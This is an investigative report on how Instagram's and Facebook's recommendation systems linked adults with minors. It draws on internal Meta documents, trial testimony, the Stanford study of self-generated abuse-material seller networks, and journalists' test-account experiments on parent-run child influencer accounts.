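Meta told Bloomberg Law that technology it introduced in 2021 identifies adults whose activity is potentially suspicious, such as those a teenager has blocked. The company said Instagram does not suggest teenagers to these adults "or vice versa". The audit and the statement can both be accurate if the auditors defined suspicious adults more broadly than Meta did for its filter. In that case, the filter still let Instagram suggest many adults to teenagers even though Meta had grounds to suspect them.

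In an internal Facebook chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections." *Facebook and Instagram's algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment*, beSpacific's repost of reporting on the New Mexico complaint, cites an employee who attributed 75 per cent of inappropriate adult-minor contact to the feature.

Either number has to be compared with a baseline, as the 26 per cent did. People You May Know exists to start friendships and may well start most of them. If it accounted for 80 per cent of all new friendships on Facebook, its share of the harmful ones would be no higher than its share of the rest. Some of the adults would also have found the same children by searching, so switching the feature off would probably have prevented fewer than 80 per cent of the connections. Still, by this figure the feature was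 the main way these adults and children became connected, and Meta controlled it completely.

Another employee asked "how on earth" Meta had not already turned off the feature between adults and children. According to the same report, executives rejected recommendations to stop the feature from suggesting adults to minors.

A ban on suggesting teenagers to adults would have required Meta to know users' ages but not their intentions. An aunt would no longer have seen her nephew among her suggestions, nor would an 18-year-old have seen a 17-year-old classmate, though they could still have searched for each other. A narrower ban covering only suspicious adults would have required a classifier, or at least a list, to identify them. Meta's analysts had evidently used some such list to count the groomers in 2019. A list too unreliable to justify closing accounts might have been good enough for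 this purpose, because an innocent adult on it would have lost only suggestions of teenagers.

Accounts differ on when Meta began to apply the narrower ban. The company told Bloomberg Law that in 2018 it started work on restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. But according to an internal document quoted by the school districts, People You May Know was "recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults and vice versa" until at least the end of 2023. Norring's packet cites a 2024 document as evidence that Meta did not begin to address the problem until the second half of 2023. The 2018 work may have covered only one app or taken years to reach users.

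Testimony in New Mexico also casts doubt on how far Meta enforced its policies. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports the testimony of Brian Levine, a computer scientist and expert witness for the state, about a 2023 email from Kevin Martin, Meta's head of global policy. Levine said Martin had listed limits on risky adults and on contact between people of very different ages, then written that Meta had never enforced them. Levine also described a document on 8 million accounts known for inappropriate interactions with children. About 31 per cent of these accounts' friends were minors, and he said the accounts had found them through Meta's recommendations.

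Meta now says in *Online child protection* that once it identifies a potentially suspicious adult, it removes young people's accounts from that adult's People You May Know suggestions. The measure applies only to adults Meta has already identified.

A platform could avoid that step by suggesting a teenager only to people who already share, say, five friends with the teenager. This should keep out complete strangers, but it would do much less against an adult who had already befriended several pupils at one school, because he would then have friends in common with many of the others. The man who follows five of the swimmers would meet the requirement once all five had followed him back.

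Meta generally responds to the documents by saying that its opponents quote them selectively. It said so when a court unsealed parts of New Mexico's complaint in January 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and at the FTC trial it objected to "out-of-context and years-old documents". Meta's objection has some basis. In her oral testimony, Norring quoted a Meta employee's remark that "child safety is an explicit non-goal this half." Her own packet shows that the employee was answering a question about grooming in July 2020 and went on to argue that staff were making it work through another project. But the fuller version hardly clears Meta, because the same employee described what the company was doing about grooming as "Somewhere between zero and negligible."

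### The argument over private accounts

While some Meta staff were measuring these suggestions, others were arguing about whether to make teenagers' accounts private by default. With that change, Instagram could still suggest a teenager's account to an adult, but the adult could not see the teenager's photos or follow the account until the teenager approved the request.

In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a senior executive at Meta, described how strangers usually make contact with girls in an email to Adam Mosseri, who became head of Instagram that year. A stranger looks up a girl, sends her a message or a friend request, and they start to talk. Rosen wrote that this "is where all the bad stuff happens."

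A year later, Meta's researchers interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, almost all of whom thought younger users and new users should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended this for all teenagers and proposed that only connected accounts be able to tag them, mention them or add them to group messages.

Meta then asked its growth team, which worked to increase user numbers and activity, to estimate the effects. "This will likely smash engagement," one employee wrote. The school districts place the remark at this stage, but *Meta's failure to prevent child sexual exploitation 'systemic,' expert testifies* (Yuan, 2026) reports it as a reaction to an announcement in July 2021.

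By March 2020 Meta had two main options. It could make new teenagers' accounts private automatically, or encourage teenagers to choose a private account, which researchers noted would carry "less risk to engagement metrics." The growth team predicted that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year under the automatic setting. Another internal estimate was that the automatic setting would eliminate 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day.

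The second option would have protected few people. Only 0.08 per cent of young users turned on a separate optional tool for limiting comments and messages from strangers.

In April 2020 Meta decided to leave the defaults as they were. Two researchers defended the decision in an internal note, arguing that tighter limits would make it harder for newcomers to get to know strangers in a good way. Such limits could, for example, hurt a teenage musician looking for an audience. But the school districts quote Meta's leaders as asking the researchers to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made", and one of the researchers had written privately that Meta should "man up and default people." The note is therefore poor evidence of what the researchers believed.

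When the proposal came up again that summer, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, predicting that within five years 2.2 per cent fewer teenagers would use the service on a given day. Staff had been preparing to launch on 2 September if Instagram's leaders approved. On 24 August an employee wrote that the company had dropped the plan because of "growth concerns" and had given the product team time to find ways to reduce the loss of teenage users.

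In a September chat reproduced in Norring's packet, a member of the growth team divided the work into two parts. The first was keeping regulators away while keeping teenagers engaged, and the second was making teenagers safe. The employee wrote that the team had "bandwidth" only for the first, although everyone thought the second was important and right, and asked who else at the company should invest in the second.

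Some opponents also doubted that private accounts would make teenagers safer. One growth employee wrote that the proposal "was never really about increasing safety", and another employee complained of "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics." That complaint is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day, unless the metrics and the estimate counted different things. Integrity metrics may count only violations of Meta's rules, and a message can be unwelcome to a 14-year-old without violating those rules.

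The districts multiply the 5.4 million by 365 to argue that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. That claim goes beyond the estimate, which the brief first describes as covering unwanted interactions in direct messages, without limiting them to those from adults. A prediction for one day also may not hold for a year. Even a tenth of the estimate would still be about half a million interactions a day.

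### From message limits to Teen Accounts

On 16 March 2021 Meta announced that it would restrict direct messages between teenagers and adults they did not follow. In July, according to Yuan, it announced that users under 16 would have private accounts by default.

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that the private-account plan originally covered all users. The version Meta launched applied only to new users under 16. It asked them to choose between a public and a private account, with private already selected, rather than making their accounts private automatically. The school districts say Meta knew this would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of growth.

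That same July, Meta learned from an internal survey that 13 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, overwhelmingly from strangers. Many of those teenagers must have had older accounts that the new default did not cover, so the survey is better evidence of how common the problem was than of how well private accounts worked. The districts nevertheless treat it as a sign that the new protections had failed.

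In February 2022 Meta declared an internal emergency after finding that, despite its message limits, teenagers were receiving message requests from adults they weren't connected to. Half of all message requests to teenagers came from adults. The software did not block senders whose age Meta could not predict, senders who had given no age, or people outside the United States who said they were teenagers. An adult could evade the restriction by lying about his age. Meta's staff knew that groomers often did this, and one employee wrote that the company's age models were "totally blind to this extraordinarily obvious exploit."

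In written answers to the Senate, Meta (2024) said that Instagram users could send only one message, without images, to someone who did not follow them, until the recipient accepted the request to chat. It also promised stricter default message settings for teenagers under 16, or under 18 in certain countries.

Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024. They are private by default and accept messages only from people the teenager follows or is already connected to. A user under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings. According to the school districts' brief, Meta did not extend private defaults to all existing teenage users until the end of that year, about five years after its researcher recommended them.

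At the New Mexico trial, Meta's lawyer Leslie Pope showed the jury a timeline of safety measures going back to 2012. Levine had said that setting teenagers' accounts to private did not require advanced computer science. "But that's what Meta did, right?" Pope asked. Levine agreed, and said he wondered why the company had not done it earlier.

Teen Accounts still depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. The districts quote an internal estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of teenagers had registered as adults, and other estimates went as high as 60 per cent. If a 14-year-old signs up as 19 and Meta does not discover her real age, her account starts out public. A rule against suggesting teenagers to suspicious adults would not protect her either, because the system would count her as an adult.

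## Instagram's networks of sellers and buyers of abuse material, 2023

In 2023, researchers found hundreds of Instagram and Twitter accounts on which people who appeared to be teenagers openly sought buyers for sexual images of themselves. Such images are called self-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal came across the trade and asked the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the misuse of social media, to check their findings. Thiel, DiResta and Stamos (2023) published the results on 7 June in *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM*. Horwitz and Blunt (2023) reported them in the Journal the same day in *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network*, along with work by Brian Levine's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Levine later testified for New Mexico against Meta. David Thiel and Alex Stamos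 had both worked on safety at Meta, where Stamos was chief security officer until 2018.

### Counting sellers without looking at the images

Researchers who save CSAM risk breaking the law, so the Stanford team had to study the trade without collecting the material. This was fairly easy on Instagram because the sellers knew the platform's rules on nudity and kept explicit images off their accounts. They advertised mostly in Stories, which disappear after a day. The researchers found accounts using search terms from the Journal, recorded public information about them, and mapped who followed whom.

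Collecting posts from Twitter was riskier because the site allows explicit images of adults, and the software could easily have saved illegal images as well. The team had the software check each image with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known CSAM, and then discard it. The researchers reported any matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children without viewing them.

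Researchers identified 405 seller accounts on Instagram and 128 on Twitter. Most gave an age between 13 and 17. Together, 112 of the Instagram sellers had 22,000 unique followers.

It is much less clear how many of those followers were buyers. The notes to *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, a Stanford Law School podcast with the three researchers, mention "tens of thousands of likely buyers". But a follower might also be another seller, a bot or a curious classmate. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site that summarized the study, the researchers identified 58 accounts in the follower network as probable buyers, many of them using their real names.

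### What recommendations added to search and messages

A buyer who knew the right words could find a seller by searching, negotiate by direct message, pay through an app or with gift cards, and receive the images through a file-sharing service. Instagram also promoted sellers to anyone who looked at one account in the network, "allowing for account discovery without keyword searches", according to the study quoted in CNBC's *Instagram's algorithms are promoting accounts that share child sex abuse content* (2023).

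When researchers used a test account to view a single account in the network, Instagram immediately suggested others that seemed to belong to sellers and buyers. Following a handful of these flooded the test account with content that sexualised children. Thiel said on the Stanford podcast that a user who followed a few sellers could easily get a page recommending 40 or 50 more.

Sellers and buyers in an illegal market usually have trouble finding each other, because wide advertising attracts the police. A recommendation system that learns from users' behaviour can connect them, and it works especially well when the interest they share is rare. Suppose two sellers have 200 followers each on a platform with 1.3 billion users, roughly Instagram's size in 2023. If people followed accounts at random, the two sellers would share 0.00003 followers on average, so ten shared followers could hardly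 be a coincidence. Two footballers with 130 million followers each would share 13 million by chance, so their overlap reveals much less about what those followers want.

Sometimes a brief visit to an account seemed to be enough for Instagram to recommend it to other people. Sarah Adams, a Canadian who campaigns against child exploitation, told Horwitz and Blunt that she had viewed an account with more than 10,000 followers for a few seconds to report it for promoting incest. Over the next few days, parents who visited her profile told her that Instagram was recommending that account to them. She blamed her brief visit, but one of her followers had sent her the account, so others may also have viewed it and strengthened the link. Meta said that the account broke its rules and that it had failed to enforce them.

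Recommendations also undermined Meta's removals. BOOM reports that a month after the researchers identified the accounts, only 31 of the 405 Instagram sellers were still active, but that hundreds of new or revived accounts had appeared on Instagram and Twitter. Stamos called the networks "self-healing". A seller who lost an account could open another and reconnect with surviving accounts, and the algorithm would then promote the new account to the rest of the network. After Meta's initial sweep, Levine viewed one of the remaining sellers, and Instagram still suggested new ones.

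Stamos concluded that Meta had to remove a whole network at once, because the surviving accounts would otherwise give the recommendation system enough information to rebuild it.

### Twitter's broader suggestions and its broken filter

Twitter suggested sellers less often than Instagram did. A letter to Meta from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023) cites the Stanford report as calling Twitter's recommendation algorithm "more conservative" than Instagram's. Thiel explained that Twitter would suggest a few accounts related to the one a user was viewing, then large, prominent ones such as the NBA's. A buyer would still have received some useful suggestions, but would have had to search more himself.

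Twitter did worse at detecting known CSAM. Between 12 March and 20 May 2023, the Stanford software found more than 40 matches in about 100,000 tweets, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). Twitter should have blocked these images automatically, since their fingerprints were already in databases that companies use. The researchers no longer knew anyone on Twitter's safety staff and had to reach the company through an intermediary. Twitter then appeared to fix the fault. Catholic News Agency reported that Twitter told the researchers the databases contain some false positives, which its staff filter out by hand. That might account for a few of the matches, but the apparent fix suggests that Twitter's detection had also failed.

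The two companies' failures call for different remedies, because a working filter would have caught the images on Twitter but done little about the sellers on Instagram, who did not post such images there. A company can report a large amount of CSAM and still miss sellers whose advertisements contain none. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook and Instagram sent the National Center more than 3.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation. According to Meta (2023), 3.6 million of these concerned photos and videos that people had shared or reshared, and only 48,000 involved inappropriate interactions with children.

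Instagram had 3.2 times as many identified sellers as Twitter, but these counts alone don't show that Twitter had fewer because its recommendations were weaker. Horwitz and Blunt describe Instagram's user base as far larger than Twitter's. If it was more than 3.2 times as large, Twitter had more identified sellers per user.

The evidence on removals is also mixed. Horwitz and Blunt reported that Twitter took sellers down far more quickly than Instagram, but by BOOM's figures, 17 per cent of the Twitter sellers were still active after a month, compared with 8 per cent of those on Instagram. Perhaps Instagram's sellers had lasted a long time until outsiders drew Meta's attention to them.

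The Stanford researchers wrote that this type of content did not appear to proliferate on TikTok, and that Snapchat, which people use mainly for direct messages, did not help create such networks.

### How much the study could establish

The Stanford researchers did not know who ran the accounts. The Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online*, describes them as "purportedly operated by minors". Some could have belonged to scammers, to impersonators reselling other people's images, or to someone exploiting the child shown. The researchers thought most of the underage sellers were acting of their own accord, but Levine saw signs of sex trafficking in some accounts. Outsiders had no reliable way to tell these cases apart.

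No one outside Meta knew the size of the market either. The researchers estimated that 500 to 1,000 such accounts were active on Instagram at a given time. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz and Blunt they estimated that the number of accounts that existed primarily to follow content sexualising children was in the high hundreds of thousands or even millions, but much of that content was not for sale, and some of it was legal.

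Meta responded that users saw child exploitation in fewer than one in 10,000 posts they viewed. That rate is compatible with a thriving market. If the 22,000 known followers had seen nothing but child exploitation on Instagram, everyone else had seen none, and all 1.3 billion users had viewed the same number of posts, the rate would have been about one in 59,000. Stamos objected that such averages suit hate speech, where the aim is to protect people from posts they do not want to see, but buyers of CSAM want to see it.

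The study's most important gap is that it did not show how many real buyers reached sellers through Instagram's recommendations, and how many came through search, through sellers promoting one another, or because Instagram was where the teenagers were. The researchers called recommendations "a key reason" for Instagram's effectiveness as a place to advertise CSAM (quoted in NY1, 2023), but Thiel said the team had explored the network mainly through searches and follower lists. The test accounts did show that recommendations could lead a buyer from one seller to many.

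Meta could have found out how followers reached a seller's account by checking what they had clicked on just before following it. Its 2019 figures on groomers' follow requests show that it could do this kind of count.

### The suspicious-adult classifier and the 2023 task force

Meta already had a classifier for identifying suspicious adults when the Stanford report came out. The company had raised the idea in March 2021, in *Continuing to Make Instagram Safer for the Youngest Members of Our Community* (2021), and launched the classifier that July in the United States, Australia, France, Britain and Japan. Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) gives the example of an adult whom a young person had recently blocked or reported. Instagram would no longer show such adults young people's accounts in Explore, Reels or account suggestions. They could still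 find these accounts by searching for usernames, but could not follow them. They also could not see young people's comments on other people's posts, or comment on young people's own posts.

Meta banned recommendations between certain users. At first, it described the ban only as hiding teenagers from suspicious adults. In November 2022 the company announced that Facebook would also stop suggesting those adults to teenagers, Rappler reported. By September 2023 Meta said the ban worked in both directions on Facebook and Instagram, but an internal document quoted by the school districts casts doubt on this for People You May Know.

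The 2021 ban was poorly suited to the market that Stanford found. Sellers looking for customers had no reason to block buyers, as a teenager might block a man who sent her unwelcome messages. Thiel said that large-scale safety systems were designed to detect older men contacting many young users, not minors marketing their own images. The ban also did nothing to stop Instagram from connecting suspicious adults with one another.

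In June 2023 Meta set up a task force, which at times had more than 100 members. The company blocked thousands of hashtags and found that a software fault had kept it from processing a substantial portion of users' reports. It also removed an option that had let people continue past a warning that their search results might contain CSAM. Meta declined to tell the Journal why it had offered this option. Thiel said the company had built the warning for subjects such as eating disorders and then reused it for something completely illegal. In early 2024, Senators Dick Durbin and Ted Cruz asked how often users had seen the warning and clicked through it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Judiciary, Commerce Committee Leaders Want Answers From Meta on ‘Pedophile Network’ Story*.

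Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn, who had questioned YouTube in 2019, called the task force an "anemic response" in a letter of 21 June published by the U.S. Senate (2023). They said that sellers were still advertising. Instagram had rejected the senators' own report about one such account.

The task force's main change to recommendations came in December. Meta said in *Our Work To Fight Online Predators* (2023) that its classifier now considered more than 60 signals, including repeated searches for suspicious terms. The company would use the results to stop suspicious adults from following one another on Instagram and to avoid recommending them to one another in Explore and Reels. Facebook would stop suggesting groups in which a certain percentage of members seemed suspicious. This addressed the buyers' side of the market more directly, because a man's own searches could now help flag him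 even if no teenager had complained about him.

Meta also began to automatically disable accounts that showed enough of the signals. Disabling an account calls for stronger evidence than withholding a suggestion. Meta disabled more than 20,000 accounts this way in August 2023 and more than 90,000 by the end of the year.

Meta's larger totals are hard to interpret. It disabled more than 2.6 million accounts for child sexual exploitation between August and December 2023, or about 520,000 a month. But in January, months before the task force existed, it had disabled 490,000 for violating its child-safety policies. If the two figures count similar violations, the monthly rate had risen by only about 6 per cent. It is also unclear from these totals how many of the accounts belonged to people who had already had one disabled. Meta also started to block devices, more than 250,000 of them on Instagram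 between August and the end of November, which should have made it harder for people to return.

### Testing the changes

The Stanford group repeated a smaller version of its study in September 2023, before Meta announced the wider use of its classifier. It identified 162 likely sellers and 70 likely buyers on Instagram, and 81 sellers on Twitter. These counts are lower than those in the June report, but they do not show that the market had shrunk. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem*, the group gathered most of the new data within a week, whereas the original work took months. It also could not tell how many of the accounts came from the original network.

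Instagram now blocked the searches that had previously produced only a warning, and both platforms had restricted many of the hashtags that sellers used. The sellers mostly kept to their old strategy, but they altered blocked terms slightly, which was enough to get round filters that looked for exact matches. More of them also claimed to be 18 or 19 while hinting elsewhere that they were younger. The researchers confirmed that one self-described 14-year-old was an adult.

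On Twitter, the researchers saw people who bought and sold legal pornography urging others to report accounts that offered CSAM. They found nothing similar on Instagram, where the ban on adult content may give legal sellers a reason to avoid attention. The researchers suggested this difference could help explain why Twitter seemed to remove underage sellers faster, but they could not test the idea.

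The researchers could also no longer scan Twitter automatically for known CSAM, because the company had ended the data access that academic researchers relied on. As a result, they could not confirm that the fault from the spring remained fixed.

In December the Journal published the results of its own tests in an article that To Vima republished. After the Journal's test accounts viewed public Facebook groups where people discussed children sexually, Facebook recommended similar groups. One group the reporters examined had 200,000 members. Instagram's search autocomplete suggested explicit alternatives to a phrase Meta had blocked. When Meta blocked one of those too, autocomplete generated others from what people typed.

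Meta told the Journal that it had hidden 190,000 groups from search but that the work had gone more slowly than it would have liked. It rejected bluntly restricting features that also connect people with acceptable content, and a spokesman gave cancer support groups as an example of what recommendations make possible. Google made much the same argument to the Senate about recommending videos of children. Meta could have stopped recommending groups with overlapping suspicious members without affecting cancer patients, who do benefit from a system that is good at finding the few people who share a rare experience. Thiel said that such suspicious groups were easy to rank by their shared membership, and the ones at the top were "overwhelmingly problematic".

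The Journal also cited planning documents in which Meta told its safety staff that reducing "advertiser friction" and avoiding mistakes that limited well-meant use of its products took priority over traditional work on harmful content. Meta replied that keeping the community safe was a given for those staff. It had laid off some child-safety specialists that year, though it said the staff it dismissed in Dublin had handled child-safety cases only occasionally.

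Platformer's *How Facebook helps predators find each other* acknowledged that Meta had invested more in child safety than many other social networks and that predators keep changing their tactics. But it distinguished between predators using a platform, which any open network has to deal with, and the platform's decision to recommend them to one another. It argued that Meta could have stopped making these recommendations years earlier, given what had happened at YouTube.

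### Studies since 2023

Later research on X (formerly Twitter) again found networks returning after removals. In New Geopolitics' *X-ploitation*, a researcher describes an operation spreading CSAM that resumed within a week of X suspending accounts, though it was smaller and less visible. A South African research group found a network of accounts spreading such material on X, according to allAfrica's *Click, Pay, Exploit!* (2025). Removed users can return with a new account within days, according to a report on X and Telegram republished by Newstrends (2025).

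These findings suggest that counting removed accounts is a poor way to judge Meta's ban on recommending suspicious adults to one another, though they concern a different platform and can't show whether the ban has worked. A better test would measure how many sellers and buyers Instagram suggests to an account that has just viewed one, as the researchers did in 2023, and how many real users follow those suggestions.

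Even a complete ban would leave sellers other ways to find buyers. *Just in Plain Sight* (2025) examines a campaign that distributed CSAM through 1,026 domains on the ordinary web and recruited new users through a network of referrals from existing ones.

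## Parent-run accounts of girls and their adult male followers, 2023 to 2025

Instagram does not let children under 13 hold accounts, but it lets adults run accounts that feature them. Thousands of parents do so for daughters who dance, compete in gymnastics or model clothes. The photos are generally legal. Unlike most of the families whose home videos spread on YouTube in 2019, many of these parents hope strangers will follow the accounts, so hiding the girls from strangers would defeat the purpose.

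### What Reels showed to followers of young athletes

In 2023 The Wall Street Journal observed that these girls often had large numbers of adult men among their followers, and that many of the followers also showed an interest in sexual content. To find out what Instagram would recommend to such a follower, its reporters created adult test accounts, followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teenage and preteen influencers, and recorded what appeared in Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos. The Journal published the results that November, and Fox Business republished the article as *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*.

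Reels showed the test accounts suggestive footage of children and overtly sexual videos of adults, with advertisements for well-known brands in between. In a second test, the accounts also followed some of the girls' followers, and the recommendations got worse, mixing adult pornography with videos that sexualised children.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests and got similar results. It also found that Instagram regularly recommended pictures and videos of clothed children who appear elsewhere in confirmed CSAM. The Journal told Meta about its findings in August, and both the Journal and the Centre kept testing. In mid-November the Centre was still receiving sexualised posts of adults and children, so a brief malfunction is an unlikely explanation.

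The Journal reported no test of an adult account with other interests, such as one that followed only adult gymnasts or only chefs. It is therefore hard to know how much of the adult material came from following the girls, since Reels may offer some of it to many new adult accounts. The missing comparison matters less for the videos that sexualised children. Meta says inappropriate content is rare on Instagram, so a steady supply of it needs an explanation other than chance.

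Advertisers reacted quickly. Match Group, which owns Tinder, had begun cancelling some advertisements in October after what it considered an unsatisfactory response from Meta. It then halted all its advertising on Reels and stopped promoting its major brands on any Meta platform. The dating company Bumble suspended its advertisements on Meta's platforms, and Disney pressed Meta for better controls. Meta told advertisers that it was investigating and would pay for outside audits of how often their advertisements appeared beside unacceptable content. Such audits protect brands, but Meta could satisfy them by moving the advertisements while still recommending the same videos to the same men.

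Two former Meta employees told the Journal that a safety review before Reels launched in 2020 had warned that the product would chain together videos of children and inappropriate content. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, who also testified about Instagram's private-account plan, said the review recommended that Meta either improve its detection or not recommend videos of children at all, and that Meta did neither at the time. Samantha Stetson, a Meta vice president, replied that the company had tested Reels for nearly a year with robust safety controls.

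The review's second option was the blanket recommendation ban that senators had urged YouTube to adopt a year earlier. According to company documents the Journal saw, Meta broadly barred its safety staff from making changes that might measurably reduce the number of daily users, and a blanket ban could well have done so.

### The objection that the tests were "manufactured"

Meta said the Journal's tests produced a manufactured experience that did not represent what billions of people see. This is surely true of the typical user. An aunt who follows her niece's gymnastics account also follows friends, recipes and perhaps a football club, so Instagram has many other interests to draw on, while the test accounts gave it only one. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies recommendation systems, told the Journal that niche content sends a much stronger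 signal than general content. The tests did not measure how often real users get such a feed.

The reporters were asking about a narrow group of users, and they had seen such users' accounts among the girls' followers. They chose which accounts to follow but not which videos Instagram showed them in return. The links between gymnasts and pornography presumably came from the behaviour of real people on Instagram.

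Six months later, an experiment with advertisements provided a better comparison. A jeweller had promoted photos of a five-year-old wearing a charm to people interested in parenting and ballet, and found that Instagram had shown them almost entirely to adult men. *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (Keller and Valentino-DeVries, 2024) describes how The New York Times promoted the same photos from two test accounts, along with other advertisements that showed the clothing and jewellery without the child, or with a black box over her. The reporters chose topics with an estimated audience of mostly women, according to Meta's own tool.

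| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's estimate of the potential audience | 32% | 68% |
| Actual audience, clothing and jewellery only | 64% | 33% |
| Actual audience, child wearing them | 95% | 4% |

Even without the child, the advertisements reached about two men for every woman. With the child in the picture, they reached about 24.

Meta called this test a "manufactured experience" too. It pointed out that advertisers compete to reach women, which makes men easier to reach, and that the Times's advertisements were low quality because they came from new accounts and had no text. Those points may well explain why a picture of a necklace went mostly to men, but Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University, a specialist in testing algorithms, told the Times that they don't explain the difference between the second and third rows. He thought the system had found men who were easy to reach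 and had interacted with similar pictures.

Seeing an advertisement does not show a man's motives. Some of those who replied said they were concerned for the girl, while others sent sexual messages. The Times found that the people who liked the photos, commented or wrote to the accounts included four convicted sex offenders and five more men with arrest records for crimes against children.

Advertising and Reels use different systems, so the experiment doesn't repeat the Journal's test, but Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist, said there were "huge similarities between the models". Small businesses had also noticed the same pattern without using test accounts. The owner of a dancewear shop said that men made up as much as 75 per cent of her audience unless she excluded them, and that few of them bought anything. She said she would love to "just block all guys". She now advertises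 only to women and shares fewer photos of child models in her ordinary posts. A children's clothing company also advertises only to women, even though fathers and grandfathers are among its regular customers.

### Who follows five thousand girls

The same two reporters, Valentino-DeVries and Keller, had already reported on about 5,000 parent-run accounts in *A marketplace of girl influencers managed by mums and stalked by men*, published in February 2024. The project began when Valentino-DeVries searched several social networks to see whether preteen influencers existed, she said in *How The New York Times Uncovered and Visualized Dangers*, an interview republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. She found girls posing like adult influencers on accounts that were labelled as parent-run and offered ways to send money or gifts.

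Parents whose accounts turn up in such a search probably want an audience more than most, so the results are better evidence about aspiring influencers than about parents who post for relatives.

Meta does not publish the sex of an account's followers, so the Times used estimates from Modash and HypeAuditor, two companies that analyse social media audiences with their own algorithms. The estimates are presumably least reliable for followers who hide their names and faces, as many of the men did. Men made up about 35 per cent of the overall audience by these estimates. Many accounts had a few thousand followers, mostly female, but many of those with more than 100,000 followers had audiences that were over 75 per cent male, and a few had audiences that were over 90 per cent male.

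A hypothetical account grows from 3,000 followers, including 600 men, to 100,000, including 75,000 men. The number of women rises about tenfold, from 2,400 to 25,000, while the number of men rises 125-fold. Men make up more than three quarters of the new followers, so without them the account would have stayed fairly small.

The Times did not follow individual accounts as they grew, and the pattern it found could have several explanations. Men's likes and comments may have led Instagram to promote the accounts. Parents who posted more revealing photos may have attracted both men and larger followings, or perhaps only parents who tolerated the men ended up with large accounts. All three explanations could be true.

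One of the audience firms also counted 32 million connections between male followers and the 5,000 accounts, an average of 6,400 per account. These represent fewer than 32 million men, because the firm's total counts a man once for each account he follows. One man who responded to the Times's jewellery advertisement followed 140 of the accounts.

The reporters also downloaded about 3 million images the accounts had posted and used software from Google and Microsoft to rate how suggestive each one was. They counted only the images on which both programs agreed. Suggestive pictures tended to get more likes and comments, a pattern parents could notice by watching those counts.

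Many parents tried to keep the men away from their daughters' accounts. The mother of a six-year-old with about 3,000 followers said she blocked accounts first thing in the morning and last thing at night. Parents told the Times that if they blocked too many people in a day, Instagram limited their ability to block or follow anyone else. Meta said that accounts can be restricted for many reasons, so it was hard to know why these parents' accounts had been. A limit on rapid blocking made it harder for parents to remove these followers, though it might make sense against automated accounts. When parents reported abusive users, including one who had offered money for sex with a child, Meta sometimes replied that the messages broke no rule or that its staff had no time to review them.

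### Reach, income and engagement

The Wall Street Journal's *The Influencer Is a Young Teenage Girl* (2024) describes a mother in the American Midwest who started an Instagram account to share photos of her daughter dancing. At times she spent two to four hours a day blocking users and deleting comments. Clothing companies began to send free outfits, and the girl decided she wanted to be an influencer. Her mother understood that Instagram promotes posts that get engagement, and that the men she was blocking lingered on the photos, liked them and commented. Driving them away would probably have ended her daughter's plans, so she began blocking fewer of them. Within a year of its launch, the account had more than 100,000 followers.

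"It's not that I liked it, ever," she told the Journal.

When men like and comment on a girl's post, they raise the predicted engagement of her next one, so Instagram shows it to more people, some of whom follow her. Companies offer clothes or money to accounts with large followings. Instagram gets more time on the app from the men and more posts from the family, while the girl bears the risk. A parent who blocks the men gives up reach and income, while other girls' accounts continue to compete for the same sponsors.

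The money can be tempting. Valentino-DeVries and Keller found that the most successful girls could ask sponsors for $3,000 a post, though others got only discounts. The Midwestern girl had saved about $20,000, mostly for a car and college. In *Girl Influencers*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the Times investigation, a mother in Alabama worries that children who stay off social media will be left behind, while a mother in Australia regrets having fed "a pack of monsters".

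Sponsors use follower counts to estimate how many potential customers they will reach, but the counts may overstate that number, since the dancewear shop's experience suggests that men who follow young dancers rarely buy leotards. A sponsor that looks only at the total can't see how many followers are men. That breakdown appears on the account's own dashboard, where the Midwestern mother saw that 92 per cent of her daughter's followers were male. Her figure came from Instagram, so the large male shares in the Times's sample are not just caused by errors in the audience firms' estimates.

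The mother also tried milder photos, but they did not bring a mostly female audience. After an activist showed her that men were trading pictures of her daughter on Telegram, a messaging app, she looked for sponsors of school clothes instead of tight dancewear, and the girl avoided swimsuits. Meta later closed the account, and their backup account reached 100,000 followers, about 92 per cent of them male. Perhaps the men from the first account followed her to the second.

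Research on YouTube suggests that the incentive to expose children extends beyond adult male followers. In *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) used software to score 4,208 videos from 56 child-centred channels for signs of exploitation, such as exaggerated distress or the exposure of private moments. Videos with exaggerated emotion had 66 per cent more views than other videos on the same channel, and those that invaded the child's privacy had 40 per cent more. Product placement was not associated with more views.

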